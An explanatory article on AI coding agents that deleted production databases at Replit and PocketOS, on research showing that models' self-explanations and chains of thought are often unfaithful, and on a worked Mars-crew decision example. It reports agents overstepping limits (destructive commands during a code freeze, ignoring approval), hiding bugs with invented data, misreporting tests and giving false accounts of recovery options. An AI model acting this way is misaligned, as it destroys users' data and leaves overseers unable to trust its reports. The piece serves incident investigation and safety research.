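Replit lets people build software by describing what they want to an AI agent, which writes and runs the code. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people starting software companies, posted about the service as he tested it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) follows his posts. On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. A day later he complained that the agent had been hiding bugs with invented data and reports, and had misreported a unit test, an automatic check on a piece of code.

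Lemkin then found that the agent had deleted his live database during a code freeze, when it was supposed to change nothing. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When he questioned the agent, it wrote that it had run commands without permission, ignored an instruction to wait for human approval, and panicked when its queries came back empty. It called this "a catastrophic failure on my part" and, at his request, rated the severity on a 100-point scale.

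The agent also wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database, and that Replit's rollback function, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore databases. On 19 July, Lemkin reported that the rollback had worked.

Replit's quick-start documentation would have settled whether a rollback could restore the database. The technology news site The Stack pointed out that the documentation listed database changes among the things a rollback reverses. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It*, which quoted a post from 20 July, still described Lemkin as unable to roll back the changes.

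That post came from Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, who wrote that the deletion should never have been possible. He also promised Lemkin a refund. The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation is probably the most useful change, because an agent without access to the live database cannot delete it, whether or not its account of its own actions is accurate. Lemkin later told Fortune that, in hindsight, he would have challenged the agent's account of the deletion instead of relying on it.

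### The PocketOS confession

In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses, and the backups stored with it. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, did this in nine seconds with a single command to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident on X as lifeof_jer, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote a list of the safety rules it had broken. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

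PocketOS learned very little from the confession that it could not have found out another way. An agent can list the rules it broke by comparing its instructions with its commands, without knowing why it ran them. Anyone with the same two texts could do that.

An AI system's reason for an action is harder to confirm than the action itself. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* reports that the agent found a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, using an access token whose wide permissions the company had not known about. The article advises readers to treat the details with caution because some of them came from the chatbot. PocketOS could check the deletion, the token and its permissions against Railway's records. Those records could not show that the agent was trying to fix a mismatch, because an invented motive would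 also fit the commands.

Crane blamed the surrounding systems more than the model's decision, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. Railway's interface let one command delete a volume without confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and the tokens gave access to more than the agent needed. An investigator could have found all three weaknesses even if the agent had written nothing about the failure. PocketOS began rebuilding its records by hand, but The Verge reports that the data was eventually recovered.

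### How a model can give a wrong account of itself

A language model builds its answer in pieces, choosing each to fit the text before it. Suppose a user asks an agent why it deleted a database. The text before the answer contains the question, the agent's commands and perhaps some angry messages, and the model's training data contains many stories about engineers who made similar mistakes. "I panicked" is a natural continuation of that text because a frightened junior engineer might say it, but it is no evidence that anything like panic took place inside the model.

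The model may also have no access to the computation that produced the act. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) gives an example from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one path estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done this, it described carrying the 1, the method taught in schools, which it had not used. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

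This finding covers only one small model and a very easy task. The method also captures only part of the computation, and in 2025 a researcher needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of a few dozen words. Analyzing a session that ran for days this way would take too long for a responder whose database has just disappeared.

An agent may also have lost the relevant context. A model can use only the text in its context window, and in a long session the surrounding software may drop or summarise older parts. Lemkin's first angry post asked whether Replit had deleted his database "between my last session and now". An agent that starts a new session after a deletion may see an empty database and a few notes, and have to guess from those what happened.

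Finally, developers train models partly on people's ratings, which can teach the models to agree with whoever is asking. Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* says that Lemkin pressed the agent hard and even asked it to write a grovelling apology letter to Replit's support staff. Goedecke thinks forcing a model to admit a mistake is a really bad idea. It is also a poor way to gather evidence, because a model trained to please will probably make the admission whether or not it is accurate.

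Tests of ordinary models support this. *Did you lie?* (2026) questioned three models about traits that nobody had deliberately trained into them, such as making up citations or promoting themselves. Llama-3.3-70B admitted to four such traits in 17.5 to 20 per cent of the 40 questions on each, while two Qwen models did so in 0 to 2.5 per cent. Some of Llama's admissions may have been accurate, since ordinary models do sometimes make up citations. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) has a clearer case. The researchers looked for confessions from models with implanted faults, and a control model with no implanted fault still produced a specific and alarming confession. Its details largely followed from the wording of the question.

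Models also err in the other direction, by understating their harmful behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) found this when it compared models' predictions of their own behaviour with what they did. When models were asked directly, the average correlation between prediction and behaviour was only 0.04, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. Their answers about how AI assistants in general would act predicted their behaviour better, with a correlation of 0.16. If a model knew much about itself in particular, the direct question should have given the better prediction.

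Anyone questioning a failed agent should avoid suggesting an answer. "List the commands you ran, in order" is a better request than "Why did you ignore me?" because it does not imply a motive and someone can check the answer against the log.

### Error and deception

Lemkin called the agent's behaviour lying. A false statement is deception if the system had the right information and produced the statement because of its effect on the reader, but an error if the system lacked that information or misread it.

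Google's Gemini CLI, another coding agent, failed a week after the Replit deletion, apparently through error. According to a report in the AI Incident Database, the agent misread a failed command, carried out further file operations based on that mistake, and permanently destroyed a product manager's files. It then produced a confession of "gross incompetence". All of this can be explained without any intention to mislead.

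Fortune notes that the Replit agent may have made up its claim about the rollback or may not have known about the recovery options. Ignorance seems more likely, because many databases can't be restored this way and the agent may not have had Replit's documentation available. The invented data and reports are more suspicious, because they made faulty software look as if it worked. But training that rewards successful-looking results could produce them without any plan to fool Lemkin in particular.

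Some false statements fit neither description well. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude for the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but they found no sign of one inside the model. They compared this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshitting, giving an answer without caring whether it is true. The Replit agent's claim that it panicked may well be another example.

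Giving the agent the missing information and asking again can help separate error from deception. If the agent sees the documentation page and still insists that a rollback is impossible, ignorance is no longer a good explanation. If it changes its answer, it may have been mistaken before, but it may also be agreeing with the user, so it is better to ask in a fresh session without accusing it. Models have sometimes hidden information from people who read their reasoning, so an innocent-looking transcript does not rule out deception.

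Whether the agent was ignorant or deceptive matters little in the first hour, because a responder should check its claim about the backup either way. It matters more to the developer later. Better documentation may fix ignorance, but if the agent was deceptive, the developer also has to doubt what it reports about the repair.

### Hints that models use without mentioning them

Many newer models write step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A responder might trust this more than an explanation written after the failure, because the model produced it before acting. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it accurately describes what influenced the answer.

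*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes a study that Anthropic published in 2025. The researchers added a hint to each of a set of multiple-choice questions, such as a user's suggestion that a certain answer was right or a grading code that gave the answer away. If the hint changed the model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 only 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation is no more likely to be complete than a short one.

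Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, or about 29 per cent of the runs that included one. Seed-1.6-Flash acknowledged the hint in 39.7 per cent of its cases and DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale in 89.9 per cent. A model's family and training predicted how often it acknowledged hints better than its size did. Across the 12 models, hints that appealed to consistency were acknowledged least often (35.5 per cent), followed by suggestions from the user (53.9 per cent). An agent questioned after a failure may therefore leave out the influence of the questioner's own suggestions.

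These figures are better than Anthropic's, but they depend on how the cases are classified. When Young classified the same cases in three ways, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on users' suggestions two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of final answers. He infers that the models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that final answers are short and leave most things out. Either way, an investigator should read the reasoning recorded before the act as well as the account given afterwards.

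Whether a model reports an influence also depends on the type of influence. In another experiment that Young describes, Cornish and Rogers gave 445 logical puzzles to DeepSeek-R1. The model acknowledged harmful hints 94.6 per cent of the time, but helpful ones less than 2 per cent of the time. A model may therefore report an obviously improper influence quite reliably but leave out a harmless-looking one that caused the failure.

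Planted hints are artificial, since an agent at work rarely comes across a note that gives away the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tested models on ordinary questions without hints. It looked for signs of unfaithful reasoning, such as a model giving the same answer to logically opposite questions and justifying each with a different line of reasoning. Models trained to reason at length were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

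### Whether a model can observe its own state

Most tests of self-explanation compare what a model writes with what it does. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead changed a model's internal state and tested whether it noticed. He recorded the activity pattern that a word such as "dust" or "secrecy" produced in the model, and later added that pattern while the model answered a prompt unrelated to the word. The prompt explained that someone might have injected a thought, and asked whether the model detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, so that it could not infer the injection from its own output.

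Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20 per cent of the time with 50 randomly chosen words and the best settings. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. This is good evidence that a model can sometimes report something real about its internal state. However, successful reports often included details that Lindsey could not verify, such as how intense the thought felt. A model can therefore mix a true observation with invented description in the same sentence.

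In another experiment, closer to what a responder wants to know, he inserted the word "bread" into the model's answer as if the model had written it, then asked whether it had meant to. The model normally answered that the word was an accident, but when he also added the pattern for "bread" to its earlier internal activity, it answered that the word was intentional. So an agent asked whether it meant to delete a database may base its answer on its earlier internal activity and still be wrong.

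*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) extended the injection test to models with public weights. At one setting, Gemma3-27B detected 10.8 per cent of the injections and gave no false alarms. When the researchers removed the part of its internal activity associated with refusing requests, detection rose to 63.8 per cent, with 7.3 per cent false alarms. Training that teaches a model to deny having thoughts may therefore hide some of its ability to report on them. Before any such training, the model reported an injection about 40 per cent of the time whether or not there had been one, so its reports could not be used to detect injections.

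These results suggest that developers could make self-reports much better. But the prompts in these tests mentioned an injected thought, which gave the models something specific to look for. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, two of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injection. A failed agent is closer to this situation, because nobody can tell it in advance what kind of fault to look for.

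### Finding the faulty step in a log

A responder could ignore the agent's memory and give the log to another AI system. Zhang, Yin and colleagues built a test for this in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), in an attempt to automate slow manual work. They collected failures from 127 systems in which several AI agents worked together. For each failure, human experts marked the decisive error, the earliest step where a correct action would have led to success.

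The researchers asked GPT-4o to find the responsible agent and the decisive step. It read the whole log at once, went through it one step at a time, or repeatedly split it in two and chose the half more likely to contain the error. The table averages the results over two types of system, with and without the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
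| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

GPT-4o was better at naming the agent at fault when it read the whole log, but it then did worse than random guessing at naming the step where the error occurred. The best method for finding the step did only slightly better than guessing. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, accuracy at finding the step fell to nearly zero. Two reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, did not do consistently better. All of these models are old by late 2026, and current ones may do much better, so the scores are a poor guide to what a responder could expect today.

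People also find it hard to say what went wrong. The three experts spent 84 hours on 184 failures, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15 to 30 per cent of their initial judgements. Someone with a damaged system and an impatient customer may have less time than that.

An approximate answer may be good enough, though. On the longer logs, the method that read the whole log at once located the error to within five steps 43 per cent of the time. Across many logs, all three methods also correctly identified the agent that caused the most failures. An organisation could use such a system to find a recurring weakness even if it often misjudges single incidents.

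### Training models to admit faults

OpenAI has trained a model to be more honest about its failures. After its main answer, the model writes a separate confession about whether it followed its instructions. The training rewards honesty in the confession regardless of the answer's score, so admitting to cheating doesn't reduce the model's reward.

The Decoder describes a test in which the model had to keep count of something in its sentences. It added figures such as "(12)" and "(18)" to appear to have done so, but the figures were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the count requirements. In OpenAI's stress tests, the model both broke a rule and hid this in only 4.4 per cent of cases. During training, its confessions became more accurate even as its main answers got better at fooling a weak automatic judge.

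This is considerably better than the self-reports of ordinary models, but the model's task was easier than explaining why it had failed, because it could check whether it had broken a rule by rereading the instructions and its own answer. A low rate of hidden violations also doesn't measure how often the model reports violations it did not commit, and a responder who acts on a false report could repair the wrong part.

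OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*. The experiments were fairly small, and nobody yet knows whether a more capable model could learn to seem honest in its confession while cheating in a subtler way. Confessions also come after the event, so an accurate one from the PocketOS agent would still have arrived nine seconds too late to save the database.

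*Split Personality Training* (2026) raises another concern, that OpenAI's method could in theory make the model worse at its job because it changes the same model that does the work. The paper's method instead puts the honest reporter in a small add-on that stays off while the model works, so training the reporter cannot change the model's normal behaviour. The paper also describes earlier work in which a model that learned to admit simple factual mistakes became more willing to admit hidden goals, which suggests that honesty can spread beyond the cases a developer trains for.

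A model's ordinary written reasoning can also help investigators. When Claude had to find the square root of 0.64, it wrote that it had first computed the square root of 64, and Anthropic's researchers found that step inside the model. Baker and colleagues, whose work Young summarises, argue that a chain of thought can be very useful for spotting misbehaviour even if it is not a complete record of the computation. If an agent writes "the freeze probably doesn't apply to this table" just before it deletes the table, an investigator should use that note to decide where to look, even though it may not be the whole cause.

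The Replit agent also provided some useful information, such as its report that it had broken the freeze, which Lemkin could confirm. But its statement about the rollback was false, and Lemkin would have lost the data if he had acted on it. An agent's account can thus contain accurate and badly wrong statements in the same confident tone.

### What a responder can check instead

A responder can treat each claim in a self-explanation as a lead and check it against evidence the agent did not produce. The table shows how this might work after a deletion like Lemkin's.

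| The agent's claim | What the claim may rest on | A check that does not rely on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The database is empty | A query it ran earlier, possibly on the wrong database | Count the records through a separate account |
| A rollback is impossible | A guess from how other databases work | Read the documentation, then restore to a copy |
| All the tests passed | A report it wrote itself | Run the tests from another machine |
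| It panicked | A familiar way to explain a mistake | None that confirms panic; test the circumstances instead |

Independent logs are usually the best place to start. A cloud provider's record of commands shows what the agent did and when, as long as the agent has no permission to edit it. A report written by the agent is not independent, even if it looks official. The log also has to be readable in an emergency. In 2023, NATS's engineers had a record of the fault in their system but could not interpret it.

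Logs show what the agent ordered, and a direct measurement shows the result. In software, the measurement can be as simple as counting records through an account that the agent cannot use. In a chemical plant, it might come from a pressure gauge connected straight to the tank, because a display fed by the controller can repeat the controller's mistake. The captain of Qantas 72 relied on instruments that did not get their data from the faulty unit, though other warnings misled him. Warnings also misled the crew of Air France 447.

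A responder can then test a diagnosis, preferably in a way they can undo. Restoring an old version of a database to a separate copy shows whether the backup works without changing the original. Using Replit's rollback directly was riskier because, according to the documentation quoted by The Stack, it discarded every change made after the chosen point, including the agent's conversation. Lemkin was right to want his data back, but someone in his position should first save the conversation and the current state of the project, because the rollback may erase the evidence of what went wrong.

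Investigators can test an agent's explanation of its actions by replaying the session. Suppose an agent blames an empty query result for its decision to delete a database. Investigators could run copies of the agent from the saved session, in a sandbox with no connection to the real data, giving half of them the empty result and half a normal one. Suppose six of the 20 copies with the empty result delete the database and none of the 20 with a normal result do. If the result made no difference, all six deletions would fall in the first group only about once in a hundred such experiments. This would give some support to the agent's claim that the empty result contributed to the deletion, but it wouldn't show that the agent "panicked". Replays take time and require the original model and session, so they are better suited to a later investigation than to the first minutes of an emergency.

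A second system can also check the first, but only if it does not share the fault. Another copy of the same model, given the same conversation, may well repeat the mistake with equal confidence. A different model that sees only the raw log is a better check, though it can still misread the log. Backups need the same independence. PocketOS had copies of its data, but one command could delete them along with the original. A copy with another provider, behind a password that the agent never had, would have survived.

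## Waking the crew or acting at once: a worked example

Suppose a spacecraft with six people aboard is halfway to Mars when the AI system that runs its cooling fails. The system can no longer operate the pumps and valves, but it still answers questions. Five of the crew are in induced sleep, including everyone who knows how to repair the system. The sixth, a geologist with no training on it, is awake. She can attempt the repair herself, or wake someone who knows how to do it and wait.

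Nobody has flown such a ship, but NASA and the European Space Agency (ESA) have each funded studies of sleeping crews that give some idea of how long the geologist would have to wait.

### Proposals for sleeping crews

*Torpor Inducing Transfer Habitat for Human Stasis to Mars* (Bradford, Schaffer and Talk, 2014), a study for NASA by the engineering company SpaceWorks, proposed putting astronauts into torpor, a state of inactivity with a low body temperature and a slow metabolism. The method would adapt the cooling that doctors use to treat patients after a cardiac arrest or brain injury. The astronauts would spend each six-month crossing with a body temperature of about 32 to 34°C, and would receive a sedative to stop them shivering and liquid food through a vein. Since a sleeping crew needs little living space, the habitat would weigh 52 to 68 per cent less than NASA's reference design.

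Hospitals have kept patients in this state for up to 14 days, far short of six months. The fastest rewarming under existing hospital protocols takes about two hours, at just over 2°C an hour. Doctors almost always warm patients at a quarter of that rate, which takes nearly nine hours. Bradford and colleagues think healthy astronauts might tolerate faster warming, because the protocols are for people with serious injuries. Only about 15 minutes of each hour is spent warming, and the rest is a pause for the body to adjust. Without the pauses, the fastest protocol would take roughly half an hour, but nobody has shown that this is safe.

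A crew member who has warmed up may also not be ready to take over. Bradford and colleagues had no data on how well people think after long torpor. They took some hope from black bears, which can rouse themselves quickly to fight off a threat, but fighting off a threat doesn't require the reasoning needed to find a fault in a cooling system.

To avoid leaving the ship unattended, they also designed a "Sentinel Protocol". Each astronaut would be awake for a few days and then in torpor for eight to ten, so that one person was always awake while another was cooling down or warming up. No torpor period would exceed the 14 days that hospitals have tried, but each astronaut would go through about 15 cycles in one crossing, and no patient had undergone more than five. Bradford's *Advancing Torpor Inducing Transfer Habitats for Human Stasis to Mars*, from the project's second phase, again proposed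 cycling the crew through torpor. A rotation like this could easily produce the geologist's situation, because the person on watch will often be the wrong specialist.

ESA's *Hibernating astronauts would need smaller spacecraft* (2019) describes a different plan, in which a drug would put all six astronauts into torpor for a 180-day cruise, followed by 21 days of recuperation. Automatic systems would detect faults, isolate them and keep the ship at a minimum level of performance until the crew could be revived. The 21 days are for a planned recovery, and ESA does not say how long an astronaut would need in an emergency. This plan depends even more on the automatic controller than the SpaceWorks one, because nobody would be awake to notice that it had failed.

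### Crews without prompt help from Earth

Astronauts on the International Space Station can rely on more than 80 experts in mission control, who watch the station's systems around the clock. On a trip to Mars, a radio signal would take up to 21 minutes each way. *Extreme Problem Solving II* (Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, 2022) examines how four astronauts could do the work of those experts.

The example is a real failure on the International Space Station. On 11 December 2013, the pump in one of the station's two cooling loops shut down because the loop had become too cold, putting about half the station's equipment in danger of overheating. Controllers on the ground tried to restart the pump, moved critical equipment to backup cooling and switched off what they could spare. Half an hour later, they realised that the loop was still too cold because a valve was not responding properly to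 commands. After several days of attempted workarounds, astronauts replaced the pump module on a spacewalk.

Parisi and colleagues then worked through the same failure on paper for a crew bound for Mars. The astronauts would have to make sense of more than 30 alarms in the first half hour and restart the pump before anyone on Earth could advise them. The crew succeeds within two hours in the timeline the researchers call optimistic. The geologist would probably do worse, because the Mars crew is four trained people who are already awake.

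Urgent failures are common enough to plan for. In *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, Wu, Parisi and colleagues report 67 safety-critical faults on the station between 2000 and 2018 that needed an urgent response. More than 65 per cent of them occurred by 2006, while the station was still new, as a Mars ship would be. The 11 crewed Apollo missions had 35 significant incidents, or about three each. Often the solution depended on one person's memory. When lightning struck Apollo 12 during launch, the alarms indicated a complete loss of electrical power, but a flight controller remembered seeing similar strange readings in an old test and knew which unit to switch to its backup supply.

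Much less is known about how crews cope when that help arrives late. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, a preliminary review, predicts that delays will make crews more likely to respond inadequately to unforeseen emergencies. In October 2025 a crew began a 378-day stay in a mock Mars habitat in Houston with delayed communication, but NASA (2026) describes this as research on how people live, not a rehearsal for a mission.

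### The rule

Let p be the chance that the geologist's own repair works, and q the chance that a trained colleague succeeds if he or she is ready in time. W is the time to readiness, counted from the moment she starts waking that colleague. Then:

Chance of success by improvising = p

Chance of success by waiting = q × the chance that the time available exceeds W

She should wait if the second number is larger. NASA's term "time to criticality" is close to "time available". *Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) defines it as the time from the first sign of a problem until the problem critically affects operations, if no human intervenes.

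The geologist doesn't know how long she has, so she needs a probability for each possible length of time. The simplest assumption is an exponential distribution, in which the ship's chance of passing the point of no return in the next minute stays the same however long it has already lasted. If the mean time to that point is m minutes, the chance that she has at least W minutes is e^(−W/m).

Suppose p is 0.3, q is 0.8 and W is 30 minutes. These figures are invented, and 30 minutes is about the best anyone could hope for from a crew in torpor. With a mean of 60 minutes, the chance that the ship lasts long enough is e^(−0.5), or 0.61. Multiplying this by q gives 0.49.

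| Mean time available | Chance of lasting 30 minutes | Success by waiting | Success by improvising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| 31 minutes | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 40 minutes | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 60 minutes | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.30 |

The two options are equally good when the mean is W divided by the natural logarithm of q/p, which here is about 31 minutes. This is close to W only by coincidence, because of these values of p and q. If the geologist were more skilled, with a p of 0.5, waiting would be better only if the mean were above 64 minutes.

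### Holding actions

The geologist may be able to raise the mean with a holding action, which slows or pauses the harm without repairing the fault. Even without knowing what is wrong with the cooling, she could switch off all nonessential equipment so that heat builds up more slowly. If this doubles the mean from 20 minutes to 40, the chance of success by waiting rises from 0.18 to 0.38, and waiting becomes better than improvising.

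Flight controllers do the same. After an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13, they first checked whether the alarms came from faulty instruments, then had equipment switched off to save power while they investigated. Wu and colleagues reconstructed this failure and five others, and found similar stabilising steps in all six. Some of these steps preserved a fallback. On Apollo 16, when there was doubt about the engine that would take the crew home, the command module pilot brought his craft alongside the lunar module and stayed there until engineers had ruled out a serious fault.

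But the geologist's holding action can fail. If a failed attempt has no effect, the action must work at least 61 per cent of the time for waiting to be as good as improvising. If a failed attempt halves the mean to 10 minutes, the action must work at least 77 per cent of the time.

It can also seem to work when it hasn't. In the 2013 station failure, a crew that did not realise the valve had jammed could have restarted the pump and believed the loop was safe. Parisi and colleagues point out that the loop would then have circulated fluid cold enough to freeze the heat exchanger and cause a disastrous ammonia leak. The geologist should therefore keep watching the temperature after she switches things off, rather than assume she has reached a safe state.

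Designers can do some of this work before launch. Badger and colleagues recommend simpler connections between systems, more robust materials and automatic functions that lengthen the time before a failure becomes critical. They were writing about ships left empty in Mars orbit, but a ship whose crew is asleep has much the same problem.

### When to start waking someone

The geologist should usually both wake a colleague and work on the fault, because she can start the warming and then turn to the fault. With a mean of 60 minutes, delaying the wake-up by 10 minutes lowers the chance that waiting will succeed from 0.49 to 0.41. Delaying it by 30 minutes lowers that chance to 0.29, slightly worse than improvising.

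If she starts the warming at once and quickly tries her own repair, and a failed attempt does no damage, her chance rises to 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.49, or 0.64. That is probably too high, because a fault she can't fix is more likely to be a hard one. If her colleagues could fix everything she could, their chance after her failure would be 0.71 instead of 0.8, and the combined figure would be 0.60, still much better than either option alone.

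She might hesitate for three reasons. The first is that warming could harm the sleeper. Changes in body temperature shift potassium in and out of the cells, which can disturb the heart, so Bradford and colleagues call for blood tests every three to four hours while the temperature is changing. A geologist busy with a failing ship may not be able to do these tests.

The alarm could also be false. Suppose nine alarms in ten are false and a five-minute check can identify them. If we leave out her own repair, checking first lowers the chance of saving the ship in a real emergency from 0.49 to 0.45. With six people at risk, that means an average of about 0.023 extra deaths per alarm, counting false alarms. Waking someone at once would be worse than checking first only if a needless waking had more than about a 2.6 per cent chance of killing the sleeper.

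Even then, she could start the warming and stop it if the alarm proves false. A sleeper at 32°C who warms at the fastest hospital rate stays within the torpor range for about 45 minutes. Slow warming therefore has the advantage that she can reverse the decision while she checks the alarm. A half-hour emergency warming would leave her only about ten minutes.

Supplies are the third reason. Engineers ordinarily pack about two years of food and water for a return trip to Mars, according to ESA's *Hibernate for a trip to Mars, the bear way* (2022), and much of hibernation's appeal is that a ship can carry less. SpaceWorks' main design, though, carries enough liquid food for a crew that is awake but resting. Food matters little in the first hour, but oxygen could matter a great deal. ESA discusses cutting the crew's metabolic rate by 75 per cent. If oxygen use fell by the same share and the fault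 had left the ship with a fixed supply, the oxygen would last three quarters as long if the geologist woke one more person, and three eighths as long if she woke all five. She should wake the one colleague most likely to fix the fault and leave the others asleep until she needs them.

### If waking takes several hours

Waking the crew takes about three hours, including two hours of warming and time for them to regain consciousness and hear what has happened. At the slower warming rate that doctors prefer, it would take nine hours or more. The table repeats the calculation with the same p and q, so the result for improvising is still 0.30.

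| Mean time available | Waiting, W = 30 minutes | Waiting, W = 3 hours | Waiting, W = 9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 0.18 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 hour | 0.49 | 0.04 | Almost 0 |
| 3 hours | 0.68 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| 6 hours | 0.74 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| 24 hours | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

If a fault gives her about an hour, the sleeping crew can hardly help. Doubling the time is no longer enough, since with a mean of two hours and a W of three, waiting gives only 0.18. She would have to make the ship last more than three times as long for waiting to match improvising. But for slow faults, such as a leak that will empty a tank in a day or two, the crew's torpor makes fairly little difference.

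Bradford and colleagues suggest varying the sleepers' temperatures in turn, so that at least one is always near the warm end of the range, ready to act as a first responder. At the fastest hospital rate, someone at the warm end would need about 1.4 hours of warming and someone at the cold end about 2.4. Counting only the warming, and with a mean of three hours, the shorter time raises the chance of success from 0.36 to 0.50. The gain disappears if the warmest sleeper can't repair the cooling system, so the schedule should consider skills as well as temperature.

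Earth may now be the quickest source of help. A question and its answer spend at most 42 minutes in transit, so if engineers need half an hour to think, the reply arrives within 72 minutes. Suppose the geologist has an even chance of success once she has their instructions. With a mean of three hours, the chance of success is 0.34 if she waits for Earth and 0.29 if she wakes a colleague. She should send the message and start the warming within the same few minutes. But the engineers can only advise her. Parisi and colleagues note that engineers would not send commands to the ship themselves based on old data.

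### What the disabled controller's diagnosis is worth

The cooling could have failed because of a dead pump or a jammed valve, and each needs a different repair. Before the geologist looks at any evidence, both are equally likely. The disabled controller reports that the valve has jammed. Such reports can be fluent but wrong, as the Replit deletion showed, so suppose the controller's reports are right 60 per cent of the time. A pressure gauge on the pipe, which has its own wiring, identifies the right fault 90 per cent of the time.

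Walking over to read the gauge may help her more than anything the controller can write. If she can carry out the correct repair half the time, relying on the controller's report gives her a 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 chance of success, the value used for p so far. Relying on the gauge gives her 0.45. The mean time above which it is better to wait for a colleague who needs 30 minutes then rises from 31 minutes to 52. With the mean extended to 40 minutes by the holding action, waiting gives 0.38, which is better than improvising from the report (0.30) but worse than improvising from the gauge (0.45).

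She could use both the gauge and the report. If their errors are independent, both are right 54 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.9) and both are wrong 4 per cent of the time (0.4 × 0.1). When they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.54 / 0.58, or 93 per cent. When they disagree, the chance that the gauge is right is 0.36 / 0.42, or 86 per cent. Either way she should treat the fault that the gauge indicates, so the report never changes which repair she attempts. At most, it could change a close decision between acting and waiting.

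Agreement is weaker evidence if the controller gets its information from the same gauge. Suppose the controller is still right 60 per cent of the time overall, but always wrong when the gauge is wrong. Then both are right 60 per cent of the time and both are wrong 10 per cent of the time, so when they agree, the probability that they are right is 0.6 / 0.7, or 0.86. The gauge alone gave her 0.90, so agreement should make her slightly less confident. If the controller is instead wrong in 62.5 per cent of the cases where the gauge is wrong, agreement leaves her confidence at 0.90.

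NASA has asked companies for input on AI systems that could help a crew diagnose faults without real-time support from Earth. The request is only for planning, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NASA seeks industry input on AI-driven anomaly response for Earth-independent crewed missions*. The systems would combine models of the ship's physics with machine learning. To help the geologist, they would need computers and sensors separate from the failed controller's.

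### Where the rule can mislead

In a real emergency nobody would know p or q. NASA could estimate p by putting untrained people in a simulator with hidden faults, but if six out of 20 succeeded, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.12 to 0.54. If p could be anything from 0.1 to 0.5 and q anything from 0.6 to 0.9, then with a W of 30 minutes, the mean at which waiting overtakes improvising could be anywhere from 14 minutes to two and three quarter hours. Within that range, the rule can't settle whether the geologist should wait or improvise. The values of p and q matter most for steps she can't undo. She can still start waking a colleague and try to slow the fault, since both are worth doing for almost any values of p and q.

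The exponential distribution may also be a poor fit. A battery that runs down at a steady rate gives her something more like a deadline. If she knows she has exactly 60 minutes, a colleague who is ready in 30 has the full 0.8 chance of success, rather than the 0.49 given by the exponential distribution. If she knows she has exactly 20, the colleague will be ready too late, so the chance is zero rather than 0.18. She should therefore find out early whether she can predict how much time the fault leaves her.

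The rule as stated also leaves out the damage a failed repair could do, which gives her less reason to try the more time she has. With a mean of 60 minutes, trying first is still better than only waiting, unless a failed attempt reduces her colleague's chance of success from 0.8 to below about 0.44. With a mean of ten hours, the limit is about 0.69. Her failure would suggest a harder fault, which lowers the estimated chance to about 0.71 even without damage, so almost any damage would make it better not to have tried.

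Apollo 14 shows how easily a sensible repair can go wrong. A faulty switch kept sending the lunar module's computer a signal to abort the landing, and programmers wrote a procedure to make the computer ignore it. The first versions crashed the lunar module several times in simulations, according to Wu and colleagues. The programmers corrected the procedure before the crew used it. The geologist has no simulator, so she would be testing her first version on the ship.

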